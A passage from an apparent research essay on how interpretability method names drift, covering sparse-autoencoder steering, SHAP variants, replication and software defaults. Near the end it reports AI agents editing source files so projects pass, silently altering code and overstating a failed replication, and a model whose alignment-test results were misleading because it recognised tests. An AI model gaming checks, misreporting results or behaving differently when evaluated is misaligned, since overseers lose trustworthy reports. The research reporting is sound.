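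Wang, Hu and colleagues also found that dictionaries with more interpretable features were only slightly better for steering. The rank correlation was 0.30, which means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen dictionaries steers better about 65 per cent of the time. Labels that describe inputs well are therefore a limited guide to steering.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compares four selection rules on a fixed task, so no rule could improve its score by dropping concepts. Each rule uses contrasting examples to choose many features, which are then combined into one vector. The table gives the percentage success rates on Llama-2-7B for each rule and for an ordinary mean-difference vector.

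| How the features are chosen | Knowledge conflicts | Sentiment | Detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder, mean difference | 63.6 | 45.0 | 67.9 |
| Difference in average activation | 68.5 | 59.7 | 80.8 |
| Difference in how often they activate | 68.9 | 47.4 | 73.1 |
| Both differences | 70.0 | 45.1 | 72.3 |
| Mutual information with the behaviour | 69.7 | 65.6 | 76.6 |

On sentiment, changing only the rule changed the result by 20 points. All four rules beat the mean difference on every task here, whereas the mean difference did better in AxBench. On Gemma-2-2B, however, the mean difference still did better on knowledge conflicts. These vectors use labelled examples, as the mean difference does, so the results don't support the hope that sparse autoencoders could steer well without such data. Liu and colleagues then added features that point in similar directions to the top-ranked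 ones, which improved results for all 24 combinations of model, rule and task by between 0.02 and 4.5 points.

### A partial rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels instead. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to features that were active in posts with that tag and inactive in others. After discarding rare tags and features with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches per forum. On Gemma-2-9B, steering with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline on several forums. A random sample of Neuronpedia features, steered in the same way, scored about as badly as in AxBench.

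Removing the output score made only a modest difference. This is a little surprising given Arad and colleagues' results, and it suggests that better labels can provide much of the same benefit. But prompting improved too, and stayed ahead. Jørgensen and Hansen think the tags may be easier for the model to understand. But they point out that steering nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating, so this can't explain everything.

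Their procedure selects concepts as well as features, because it looks for topics for which the dictionary has a good feature, whereas AxBench sets the topics in advance. The LoRA score they compare against comes from AxBench's concepts and from other layers. They also say that AxBench used a single strength for all features, but AxBench chose one per concept, so their method of choosing a strength for each feature differs less from AxBench's than they suggest. They "did not manage" to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with Llama Scope, another public collection of dictionaries.

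The public response from AxBench's side has been a comic rap, with lyrics that Christopher Potts, one of AxBench's authors, wrote in June 2026. It mocks sparse autoencoders in one verse and causal interpretability in another, but does not settle the technical disagreement. Potts described the exchange on a page called *Methodological disaster zone* (2026).

### When a failure should count

AxBench gives good evidence against choosing a Gemma Scope feature by its automatic label and expecting it to steer the model. Many people were doing that, so the result was useful, and later work mostly confirms it. The subtitle is broader than this evidence supports. Later papers establish that some features steer much better than others and that researchers can partly predict which ones, but none shows sparse autoencoders matching prompting on AxBench.

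But a defender can always blame the version that was tested. If choosing features by their labels fails, the defender can use output scores, and if those fail, switch to another dictionary or add neighbouring features. A method that can be repaired without limit can never be shown to fail, particularly if each repair is tuned on the benchmark that exposed the fault. Baselines rarely get the same attention. A mean-difference vector might also improve if someone spent a year working out which examples to build it from.

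To keep the repairs from continuing indefinitely, supporters could name before the test the selection rule they consider best, settle its details using other concepts, and accept a score of zero for any concept it excludes. Every method would use the same judge, instructions and search over strengths. A failure would then count against the best available version, which is about as much as a practical user needs to know.

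A broader verdict would need a search that doesn't depend on one rule for selecting features. For a sample of concepts, researchers could try every plausible feature in a dictionary, keep the one that steers best on one set of instructions, and score it on another set. If those features steered badly, a better rule for picking a single feature from the same candidates would probably not help. If the result held across several kinds of dictionary and several models, it would be reasonable to conclude that single sparse autoencoder features are poor tools for steering. Combinations of features, like those of Liu and colleagues, would still need to be tested separately.

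## SHAP values: one name for two quantities

SHAP is older than most of the methods above and much more widely used, so it shows how a substitution can develop over most of a decade. It explains one prediction at a time, such as a model's decision to refuse someone a loan, by dividing the credit for the prediction among the model's inputs. SHAP's users call inputs such as age or income "features", but these are unrelated to the features of a sparse autoencoder.

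*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defined SHAP values with one formula and calculated them with another, which it presented as an approximation. Two years later, other researchers argued that the definition was mistaken and that the supposed approximation was the right quantity.

### Sharing out a prediction

The idea comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a joint project among people who contribute unequally. Let the players join one at a time, give each the amount by which the total rises when they join, and average over every possible order. Player $i$ then receives

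$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ players and $v(S)$ is what the group $S$ earns without the others. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$. The formula gives the only division that satisfies a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that a player who never adds anything gets nothing.

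To explain a prediction, researchers treat the inputs as players. The difficulty is $v(S)$, because most models can't make a prediction from half of their inputs. Lundberg and Lee used the model's average prediction given the inputs in $S$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

In this formula $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input to explain and $X$ is an input drawn at random from the data. This is the conditional version. It is hard to compute because it depends on how the missing inputs vary among cases that share the known ones. Lundberg and Lee therefore assumed that the inputs were independent, which lets the missing ones, $X_{\bar S}$, vary as they do in the data as a whole:

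$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

If the only known input is a height of two metres, the conditional version averages over the weights of very tall people, and the independent version averages over everyone's weight.

Suppose a model has two inputs and ignores the second, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data, the two inputs are always equal and have mean zero. We want to explain the prediction at $(1, 1)$.

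| Known inputs | $v(S)$, independent | $v(S)$, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are two possible orders, so each input's credit is the average of two increases. In the independent version, $x_1$ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and $x_2$ adds nothing. The credits are 1 and 0. In the conditional version, knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, so whichever input comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing:

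$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The gap in the table would remain even with unlimited samples. Random sampling is a separate source of variation, which can make SHAP results differ between runs on the same model, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) documents. The two versions are guaranteed to agree only when the inputs are independent, a condition that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) also gives.

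### The case for the approximation

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use nearly the same example, with inputs of 0 and 1, to argue for the independent version. They separate a property in the world from the number that someone feeds into the model. Two properties may always go together in the world, but anyone can type in a pair of numbers that don't match. The numbers cause the output, whatever causes the properties. To find out what one number contributes, we should therefore set it and leave the others alone, which in Pearl's notation gives

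$$\mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

where $Y$ is the model's output. The right-hand side is the formula for the independent version, and deriving it this way doesn't require the inputs to be independent in the data. Janzing and colleagues add that Datta and colleagues had supported the same choice in 2016, before SHAP existed.

On this view, estimating the conditional version more accurately makes SHAP worse. Aas, Jullum and Løland had just improved these estimates in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), and Janzing and colleagues name their work as an example. The disagreement continued in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023), which calls the independent version a biased estimate that can lead to incorrect explanations. The independent version is biased if the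 conditional version is the right target, which is the point in dispute.

### Impossible inputs and unused ones

The main objection to the independent version is that it runs the model on inputs that could never occur. In the example, finding $v(\{x_2\})$ requires evaluating $f$ at points such as $(-1, 1)$. This does no harm when $f$ is simple, but a trained model may behave strangely on inputs unlike its training data. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) makes this objection at length, and *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) illustrates it with an image classifier that tends to output "dog" when random pixels are black. The explanation of the classifier's output for a real picture of a dog could then mostly reflect how it handles black pixels.

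A dishonest developer can exploit the same weakness. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that used race alone to classify real people but switched to a harmless rule when an input looked artificial. On criminal records from Florida, SHAP attributed the result to an irrelevant input instead of race in 84 per cent of cases. The disguise also changed some decisions, and the disguised classifier agreed with the openly biased one on only 91 per cent of new cases. A conditional version of SHAP that averaged only over realistic inputs should be much harder to fool in this way.

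But the conditional version credits inputs that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression. The model used only three of its ten inputs, yet the conditional version also credited the other seven. They warn that someone checking whether a model ignores a protected attribute could wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

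Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, see a use for the same behaviour, because the conditional version can reveal when a model depends on a protected attribute through correlated inputs without ever receiving it. Both sides can therefore appeal to fairness. The independent version is suited to checking whether a model uses race as an input, and the conditional version to checking whether its predictions carry information about race.

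Sundararajan and Najmi also object to the usual argument for SHAP, that Shapley values are unique. The theorem guarantees a single division of credit for a given $v$, but it doesn't determine which $v$ to use. They list several choices of $v$ that researchers have made, all under Shapley's name. Even averaging over the missing inputs "independently" can mean drawing those inputs together or drawing each one separately. For $f = x_1 x_2$, with both inputs 0 half the time and both 1 otherwise, the credits at $(1, 1)$ add up to 0.5 with joint draws and 0.75 with separate draws.

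The conditional version has its own variants. If no two people in a dataset share an exact value for any input, conditioning on the raw data gives every input equal credit. Researchers therefore have to smooth the data or assume a distribution, and the credits depend on how they do it. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a method they call Baseline Shapley, which fills in missing inputs from one reference case. They prove that it is the only method that meets a longer list of conditions, but the user has to choose the reference case.

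### When each version is useful

Chen and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, concluded that the right choice depends on the purpose, and supported this with two experiments. They described the independent version as "true to the model" and the conditional version as "true to the data".

In the first, they trained a model to predict defaults on a lending site and ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value. They set the inputs to their averages in that order and tracked how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much faster with the independent version. However, this result was certain in advance. In a linear model the independent version gives input $i$ a credit of

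$$\beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the input's weight and $\mu_i$ its average. That is exactly how much the model's score falls when the input is set to its average, so no other ranking could do better.

In the second, more informative experiment, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group, then ranked the genes by SHAP value. The conditional version recovered more of the 40 because it also credits genes that the model doesn't use but that are correlated with genes it does. Chen and colleagues point out that one can instead keep the independent version and fit a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

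*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), by two of Janzing's co-authors and a colleague, criticises both versions and proposes a third, which sets inputs by intervention but evaluates the model only on realistic inputs.

### What the software computes

The SHAP library can compute more than one of these quantities, and which one it returns depends on the type of model and sometimes on an optional argument.

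| Type of model | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Decision trees, with background data | Independent version |
| Decision trees, without background data | Path-dependent version |
| Any model, with Kernel SHAP | Independent version |
| Linear | Independent version, with a conditional one available |
| Neural network, with Deep SHAP | An approximation that assumes independent inputs and works layer by layer |

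For trees, the two options are named "interventional" and "tree_path_dependent" in SHAP's documentation. Since version 0.47 the default has been "auto", which selects "interventional" if the user supplies a background dataset and "tree_path_dependent" otherwise. The documentation page introduces these options with the words "Since SHAP values rely on conditional expectations", then supports the interventional option by citing Janzing and colleagues, who argue against conditional expectations.

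The path-dependent option walks down each tree, following the known value when a split uses a known input. When the input is missing, it averages the branches, weighted by how many training examples went down each. Sundararajan and Najmi found the assumption behind this unclear and asked Lundberg, who explained that it assumes the inputs follow "the distribution generated by the tree".

This is a third quantity, as a small example shows. Take two yes-or-no inputs that are both 1 in 40 per cent of cases, both 0 in another 40 per cent, and different in the rest, half each way. The model outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. It is a tree that splits on $x_1$ first and then, if $x_1$ is 1, on $x_2$. These are the results at $(1, 1)$:

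| Known inputs | Conditional | Independent | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| $x_1$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| $x_2$ | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Credits for $x_1$ and $x_2$** | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.15 |

The inputs play identical roles, so the conditional and independent versions must both give them equal credit. The path-dependent version gives $x_1$ three times as much credit as $x_2$ because the tree splits on $x_1$ first. A tree that split on $x_2$ first would make the same predictions but reverse the credits. In the earlier example, $f = x_1$, the path-dependent version gives 1 and 0, like the independent one, because a tree for that model doesn't need to split on $x_2$.

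The tree explainer in shapiq, a separate library, has a different default. It uses the path-dependent version unless the user asks for the interventional one. Even specialists have had trouble keeping track of the versions. In a GitHub discussion about why different options gave different outputs, one developer asked whether the path-dependent option would disagree too, and was told, "Yes that is also different".

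### What papers report

Nobody seems to have counted how often papers state which version of SHAP values they used. The closest survey is *CLE-SH* (2024), which examined how medical papers present SHAP results. It found, for example, that 81.8 per cent left out dependence plots, which show how an input's credit changes with its value.

A paper can describe its use of SHAP in detail without making clear which of the two quantities it computed. In its paragraph on SHAP, *Hematological Versus Clinical Predictors of Tumor Grade in Endometrial Cancer* gives the library version (0.52.0), the tree explainer and the output scale, and warns that correlated inputs make the values unstable. But the paragraph doesn't mention background data or the option for missing inputs, and under the "auto" default those determine which quantity the library computes.

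Readers can't assume that one version is standard either. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) states that the conditional version "has become standard" and credits the convention to Lundberg and Lee. But according to *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025), people use Lundberg and Lee's own popular library mainly to estimate the independent version. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues but reverses their account of who supports each version, listing Aas and colleagues with the independent version and Sundararajan and Najmi with the conditional one.

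Practical advice can go wrong in the same way. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* recommends conditional approximations for correlated inputs and later recommends the tree explainer to save computing time. Someone who followed both recommendations and supplied background data would get SHAP values computed as if the inputs were independent.

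The independent version doesn't fit the definition of a weaker version, because it answers a different question from the conditional one. By contrast, a diagonal lens is a weaker version of a full tuned lens because it can correct only some of what the full lens corrects. The independent version is arguably better suited than the original, conditional one to the claim people most often make with SHAP, that a model relied on a certain input. But readers don't know which quantity a paper computed. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions, but for SHAP on trees, one sentence naming the option and the background data would resolve most of the ambiguity.

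## What the substitutions do to replication, trust in tools and cumulative evidence

In some of the seven cases, researchers dropped or replaced a step of a method. In others, the method stayed the same, but people came to use a stronger label for it or took one version to represent all of them.

| Name | Step changed | Disclosed? | Effect on results | Fate of the usual claim | New name? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
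| Function vector | An average of activations replaces the causal choice of heads | Usually, in the methods section | No test on equal terms for mean differences; large for some other ways of choosing heads | The vector steers, but nothing shows which heads carry the task | No |
| Tuned lens | A scale and a shift per coordinate replace a full matrix, and the training target changes | Yes, but some conclusions drop the qualifier | Unknown, because nobody tried a full lens on the same gaps | Holds for scale and shift but not for rotation | Partly ("diagonal tuned lens") |
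| Activation patching | A gradient estimate replaces a separate run for each component | Yes | Slight to very large, depending on the model and task | Holds for components that exact patching confirms | Yes ("attribution patching") |
| Circuit | Tests of completeness and of each part's role fall away | Varies | Subgraphs can be faithful but incomplete | The subgraph can produce the behaviour, but the model may have other routes | No |
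| Probe described as mechanistic | None | Yes | None | The property is readable, but the model may not use it | No |
| Steering with sparse autoencoders | None, but one way of choosing features stands for all | Yes, though not in the subtitle | Other choices can double the score | The verdict holds for features chosen by label | No |
| SHAP value | An average that treats inputs as independent replaces a conditional one | In the original paper; later papers vary | Credits can change when inputs are related | A claim about which inputs the model uses arguably gets stronger | Only as a software option |

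Attribution patching is the only substitute here with an established name of its own, and it is also the one researchers have compared most thoroughly with the original method. The separate name may have encouraged those comparisons, but researchers who care enough to measure an approximation may also be more careful about naming it. Seven hand-picked cases aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

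### How names spread

Saving computation is a well-documented reason for changing a procedure, as the large speed-ups from attribution patching and relevance propagation show. Avoiding complexity is another reason, and Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind write that each extra layer of complexity brings another hyperparameter, more code and more places for bugs. However, saving computation doesn't explain why a name stays the same after the procedure changes, because attribution patching saves a great deal of computation and has its own name.

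Software defaults can change what a method's name refers to without anyone deciding to change it. For example, SHAP's default for decision trees depends on whether the user supplies background data, according to its documentation. Nobody seems to have counted the published results that depend on this default.

Second-hand descriptions of methods have also been inaccurate. The April version of Nadaf's preprint credited mean differences to Todd and colleagues, and a review credited ACDC with rediscovering "complete circuits". Other researchers may then learn a method from such descriptions, but confirming this would require tracing citations and asking people where they learned the procedure.

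The claim that well-known names attract researchers is also mostly an inference. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how the label "mechanistic" attracted students and funding, but researchers seldom record why they chose a name for a method. They may also reuse a name simply because their experiments resemble earlier ones. Nadaf describes his procedure as contrastive activation addition "applied in the function-vector setting" of Todd and colleagues. He studied similar tasks with similar prompts, so the name may have come from the experimental setting and not the procedure.

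### Repeating an experiment with a different procedure

Suppose a team reads that a few attention heads carry a task, computes a mean-difference vector on a new model and finds that it doesn't steer the model. The original finding may still be true of that model, because the mean difference could include activity from other heads that interferes with the task. If the vector does steer the model, the team has learned something useful about the residual stream but hasn't tested the claim about heads. Either way, a later summary could list the experiment as an attempt to replicate function vectors.

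A study that changes the procedure can still provide good evidence if it tests the same claim. Wang selected function-vector heads by a different rule but also intervened on each one, so his results are evidence about what particular heads do. Da Silva and colleagues kept the original causal selection when they tried function vectors on 36 models, so the failures they found count against the original claim.

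A substitution can also produce a test that nothing could fail. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers predict how much each component of a model matters, then remove the component by setting its activation to an average value and measure the effect. The original plan was to make the predictions with attribution patching. On Pythia-70m, these predictions were between 10 and 100 times too small. The paper also made predictions with integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along the path from the original activation $a$ to the average one $b$:

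$$\int_0^1 \nabla f\big(a + t(b-a)\big)^{\top}(b-a)\,dt = f(b) - f(a)$$

The left side is the prediction and the right side is the measured effect, where $f$ is the model's output as a function of the activation. They are equal for any smooth function, so a close match shows only that the numerical approximation of the integral was accurate. The paper calls the result a "tautological pass" for this reason. The equality makes integrated gradients useful for estimating an effect with little compute, but it also means they can't serve here as an independent prediction of that effect.

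### Re-running interpretability research

Reading a paper often isn't enough to find out which procedure produced its results. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that evaluates interpretability research by running its code, and gave it 30 projects. In ten of them, an AI agent had tried to replicate a published result, and in another ten, an agent had studied an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were repositories by human researchers, including the one for the original function vectors work.

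The evaluating agent answered yes-or-no checks on coherence, reproducibility and whether the findings generalise. The coherence checks included whether the code followed the plan and whether the results supported the conclusions. To check reproducibility, the agent ran the code and then repeated the study in a fresh session without access to the report. A separate agent compared the new results with the old ones and allowed a difference of up to 5 per cent.

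More than 90 per cent of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80 per cent had at least one coherence failure. These figures are high partly because the scoring was strict. The agent evaluated each project three times, and a single failure in any run counted, as did minor faults such as redundant code. The most common coherence failure was the lack of a measure of uncertainty, such as error bars.

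Three of the paper's authors reviewed the agent's judgements, one person per project, and agreed with it on more than 80 per cent of the checks. The agent caught 67 of the 87 failures they had found and 51 that they had missed. Agreement fell to about 45 per cent on average when the evaluator could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. The raters weren't independent, but the drop suggests that reading alone is a poor way to judge this kind of research.

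One check, which compares a project's plan with its code, comes fairly close to testing for name drift. It is partly meant to catch cases where someone quietly replaced the planned method with one that gave better results. Seven of the 30 projects (23.3 per cent) failed, but the check also counts missing code as a mismatch. One human repository failed because it lacked the code for two experiments reported in its paper. The failure rate therefore doesn't estimate how often researchers swap methods.

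Small changes can go unreported in a replication. In one, an AI agent studying how GPT-2 predicts acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 for the circuit it had found, but didn't mention that its code had used only the first 20 examples. On the full dataset, the correlation was 0.72. Since the change made the result look worse, it probably wasn't an attempt to make the circuit look better.

In the most striking failure, an agent tried to replicate the IOI circuit in GPT-2. The original circuit had scored 87 per cent for faithfulness, but the agent's scored −4.2 per cent, so its output slightly favoured the wrong name on average. The agent still concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suspect that it had memorised the published finding. The agent had carried out all five steps of its plan, so this wasn't a case of name drift. But a reader who saw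 only the conclusion would have counted it as another successful replication of one of the field's best-known results.

### What AI-written code may add

The human repositories passed 78.9 per cent of their checks, against 75.0 per cent for the agents' replications and 75.7 per cent for their open-ended studies, so the comparison doesn't show that AI-written research is much less reliable overall. The largest difference was in reporting uncertainty, where six of the ten human projects passed and none of the 20 agent projects did. However, the groups worked on different problems, and the human projects were exempt from the checks on following instructions.

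There is some evidence that agents change procedures without saying so. In one project, a human rater criticised the research agent for moving to GPT-2 Medium without giving a reason. The evaluating agent read the code and found that the code switched models automatically when the first one failed to load. When asked to copy and run a project's exact code, the evaluating agent itself sometimes ran only certain functions or silently altered the copy. In early tests, it occasionally edited source files so that a project would pass, although its prompt forbade this. Stricter instructions nearly eliminated the problem.

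An agent that writes a simpler version of a method could easily keep the method's name in function names, figure labels and the final report. Bai and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens, and their results date from February 2026, so they may not describe current agents. Their study suggests that having agents check code against a plan could be a partial remedy, since agents do this much faster than people. Human raters averaged 3.35 hours for each human repository, while the agent took about one hour.

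### When libraries disagree

Even if researchers follow the same procedure, their software may apply it to slightly different numbers. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes two ways to access a model's activations. TransformerLens, a widely used library, traditionally rewrites each model in its own code, which makes different models easy to study in the same way but can introduce small numerical differences. NNsight works directly on the versions in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which preserves the model's exact behaviour, but an update to Transformers can break researchers' code.

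In one such update, version 4.54, layers of Llama and Qwen models began returning only their activations, instead of a bundle of items with the activations first. Dumas writes that this caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, though he doesn't name any. Such a bug could arise in code that adds a steering vector to the first item of a layer's output. Before the update, that item held the activations for every prompt in a batch. Now it holds only those for the first prompt, so the same code steers only that prompt.

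Suppose steering raises accuracy from 10 to 90 per cent and the batch has eight prompts. The average would now be

$$\frac{90 + 7 \times 10}{8} = 20$$

and a researcher might conclude that the vector barely works. No error message would appear.

Dumas introduces nnterp, a library that puts a common interface on top of NNsight. When it loads a model, it checks that activations have the expected shape, that attention weights add up to 1 and that interventions change the output. These tests caught the problem with version 4.54 on the first day. Dumas describes them as sanity checks and warns that they can miss subtle bugs.

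TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* explains how to tell a bug from rounding error. In single precision, the library's outputs should normally differ from the original model's by less than 0.00005, and a difference of 0.0001 or more is suspicious. The researcher can then repeat the comparison in double precision, where a difference caused by rounding shrinks by about eight orders of magnitude but one caused by a bug stays the same size.

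Small numerical errors can matter more in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many sub-networks. A tiny error can send a token to a different sub-network, and the outputs may then diverge. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the logit errors for one such model, Mixtral, have a standard deviation of about 0.002 at half precision.

Some differences between libraries are deliberate. TransformerLens can adjust a model's weights to make its activations easier to analyse. One option subtracts the mean from everything that components write to the residual stream. In models that already subtract this mean before using the stream, the option changes the activations but not the predictions. For example, the activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.6, but subtracting each one's mean gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which have a similarity of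 −1. The change will probably be much smaller in real activations, which have thousands of coordinates, but a paper that compares vectors by cosine similarity should say which activations it used. The older way of loading models in TransformerLens makes such adjustments by default, while the currently recommended way does not.

SHAP on decision trees is still the clearest case of two libraries giving different results for one named method. If a user supplies background data, the SHAP library's default would give equal credit to the two interchangeable inputs in the earlier example, but shapiq's default wouldn't. Neither library has a bug, and more precise arithmetic wouldn't remove the difference.

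Software can also include warnings about what its methods can show. *reward-lens* (2026) presents a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library labels its component attribution as observational and reserves causal claims for activation patching. Component attribution, which is different from attribution patching, splits the score into what each part of the model adds directly. Across six combinations of model and measured quality, these direct contributions correlated negatively with the effects of patching. Someone who used them in place of patching to save compute would therefore tend to pick the wrong components. The test set was small, so the individual correlations are rough estimates, and the paper calls for a set 10 to 30 times larger.

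### How pooling hides a difference

Reviews often combine results from many papers, and a shared name makes it easy to group together procedures that behave differently. Suppose researchers use one name for procedures A and B. On both old and new models, A steers the model successfully 80 per cent of the time and B only 10 per cent. Most early studies used A, and most later ones use B because it requires fewer resources.

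| Models | Procedure A | Procedure B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 120 of 150 (80%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 125 of 200 (62.5%) |
| Newer | 40 of 50 (80%) | 15 of 150 (10%) | 55 of 200 (27.5%) |

A review that recorded only the shared name would report that the method works on older models and usually fails on newer ones. Researchers might then look for a change in the models that never happened, or give up on a procedure that still works four times out of five. Unless the review separated the procedures, adding more studies would only make its misleading averages more precise.

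These numbers are invented, but Nadaf's preprint describes a real mistake of the same kind. A preliminary study tested whether vectors from two differently worded prompts for a task are more interchangeable when they point in similar directions. Across three tasks combined, the correlation was −0.572, which suggested that more similar vectors were less interchangeable. But steering had almost completely failed on two of the tasks, and the negative correlation disappeared within each task. With 12 tasks, the combined correlation ranged from −0.20 to 0.13, depending on the model. Pooling different procedures can create a false pattern in the same way that pooling different tasks did here.

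### Which remedies would help

Lin and Liu propose that conferences adopt a disclosure rule with five parts:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim.
3. List the assumptions behind it in a numbered section, with reasons for believing them.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a finding that would count against it.
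5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if key assumptions were false.

They apply this to the IOI circuit. One assumption would be that the circuit includes every route by which the model solves the task, and another that patching doesn't switch on parallel routes. The example is a little unfair to Wang and colleagues, because they are criticised for not engaging with a concern that Makelov and colleagues raised a year later. Wang and colleagues had also tested completeness and reported large gaps. Still, a numbered list of assumptions would have made those gaps harder for later readers to overlook.

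The rule would help most when researchers use a weaker version to make a causal claim it can't support. It wouldn't cover the diagonal tuned lens, because Nadaf used it to ask what is readable, which is a question about association. The rule also doesn't require researchers to compare their procedure with the one whose name they use. Lin and Liu recognise that standard wording could turn the section into a formality. They want reviewers to look for substantive assumptions and tests, but they also offer templates for authors to copy, which could make the problem worse.

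The checklist by Joshi and colleagues is shorter. Researchers using it state what quantity they measured, what kind of evidence their method provides and what kind their claim requires. They also state which alternative explanations remain, how they tested robustness and where the result applies. Naming the quantity is the most useful item for detecting name drift. A researcher would have to write "the change in accuracy when I add a difference of average activations", and could then see that Todd and colleagues measured something different.

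However, the comparison between evidence and claim would miss many substitutions. Steering with a mean difference and patching a head are both interventions, on the same rung of Pearl's ladder, so a paper could use the first to support a claim about the second and still pass. Adding one item would address this: "If you use an established name, which steps did you change?" The answer could be one sentence, such as "We use the tasks of Todd and colleagues but replace their choice of heads with a mean difference."

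A reference implementation (an agreed version of the code) would save people from reconstructing a method from its description, but it helps only if papers also report the version and settings, and if the software makes important choices visible. SHAP already has an influential implementation, and its changing defaults are part of the confusion. A library could make its choices clearer by printing the name of the quantity it computed next to the result.

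A side-by-side run takes more work, but it is the only remedy here that shows whether the results change. It has to be done on the model in question, because results can differ between models. For example, a new way of choosing function-vector heads didn't change accuracy on GPT-J but left some vectors useless on Gemma-2-2B. Even identical scores wouldn't replace a missing test of the heads.

Qualifying a name takes almost no effort. "Mean-difference function vector" shows that the vector doesn't come from the original procedure. But writers can easily drop a qualifier, as Nadaf did with "diagonal" when he stated his results. "Mean-difference vector" would be safer because shortening it doesn't turn it into the name of another method. Researchers also use that term already, so it wouldn't add another name for the same thing.

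### The case for looser names

Names broaden in most growing fields, and they often have to. When Wang and colleagues extended "circuit" to attention heads, they explained the difference, and the broader word let researchers discuss related work together. If every variation needed a new name, readers would have to learn many terms for nearly the same procedure, as they almost do already with "activation patching", "interchange intervention" and "resample ablation".

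Strict rules could also burden small teams. A group with one GPU may not be able to run the original method on a large model, and reviewers could demand a comparison with that method even if the paper's claim doesn't depend on one. Nanda and his colleagues point out that simple techniques are especially useful outside AI companies because they need less computing power and infrastructure. They recommend starting with the simplest methods and developing more complicated ones only when those fail.

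They also argue that researchers should judge a method by whether it helps with a well-chosen task. Their main example concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They could therefore tell that the tests had been misleading without finding the attention heads responsible. The vector that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and it beat sparse autoencoders despite years of work on them.

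They write that "semantics are unimportant here" when discussing whether such work still counts as mechanistic interpretability. That is a reasonable view of a field's name, since a team can do useful work under any label and the label doesn't specify which procedure to run. It is also reasonable to use a broad name for a family of methods if each paper specifies which method it used. Someone who wants only to steer a model can ignore the history of a vector's name, provided they test the vector on the model and task they care about.

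The argument is less convincing when one group relies on another's results. Nanda and his colleagues say that comparisons with simpler baselines are crucial for research on methods. Such comparisons are useful only if readers know which methods were compared. If "function vectors" beat prompting in one paper and lose to it in another, a practical researcher needs to know whether both papers tested the same method. Small teams have reason to want clearer names because they can't rerun every earlier experiment. Stating which step changed requires no extra computing power.

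Usefulness on one task also doesn't establish that a method will work on another. In reply to the pragmatic view, Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task supports broader conclusions only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. They cite the failure of probes built on sparse autoencoders when the data changed. Nanda and colleagues raise a similar problem with their own example. The vector for test awareness might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. They doubt this happened but say it is important to check, and the 8 per cent figure alone can't rule it out.
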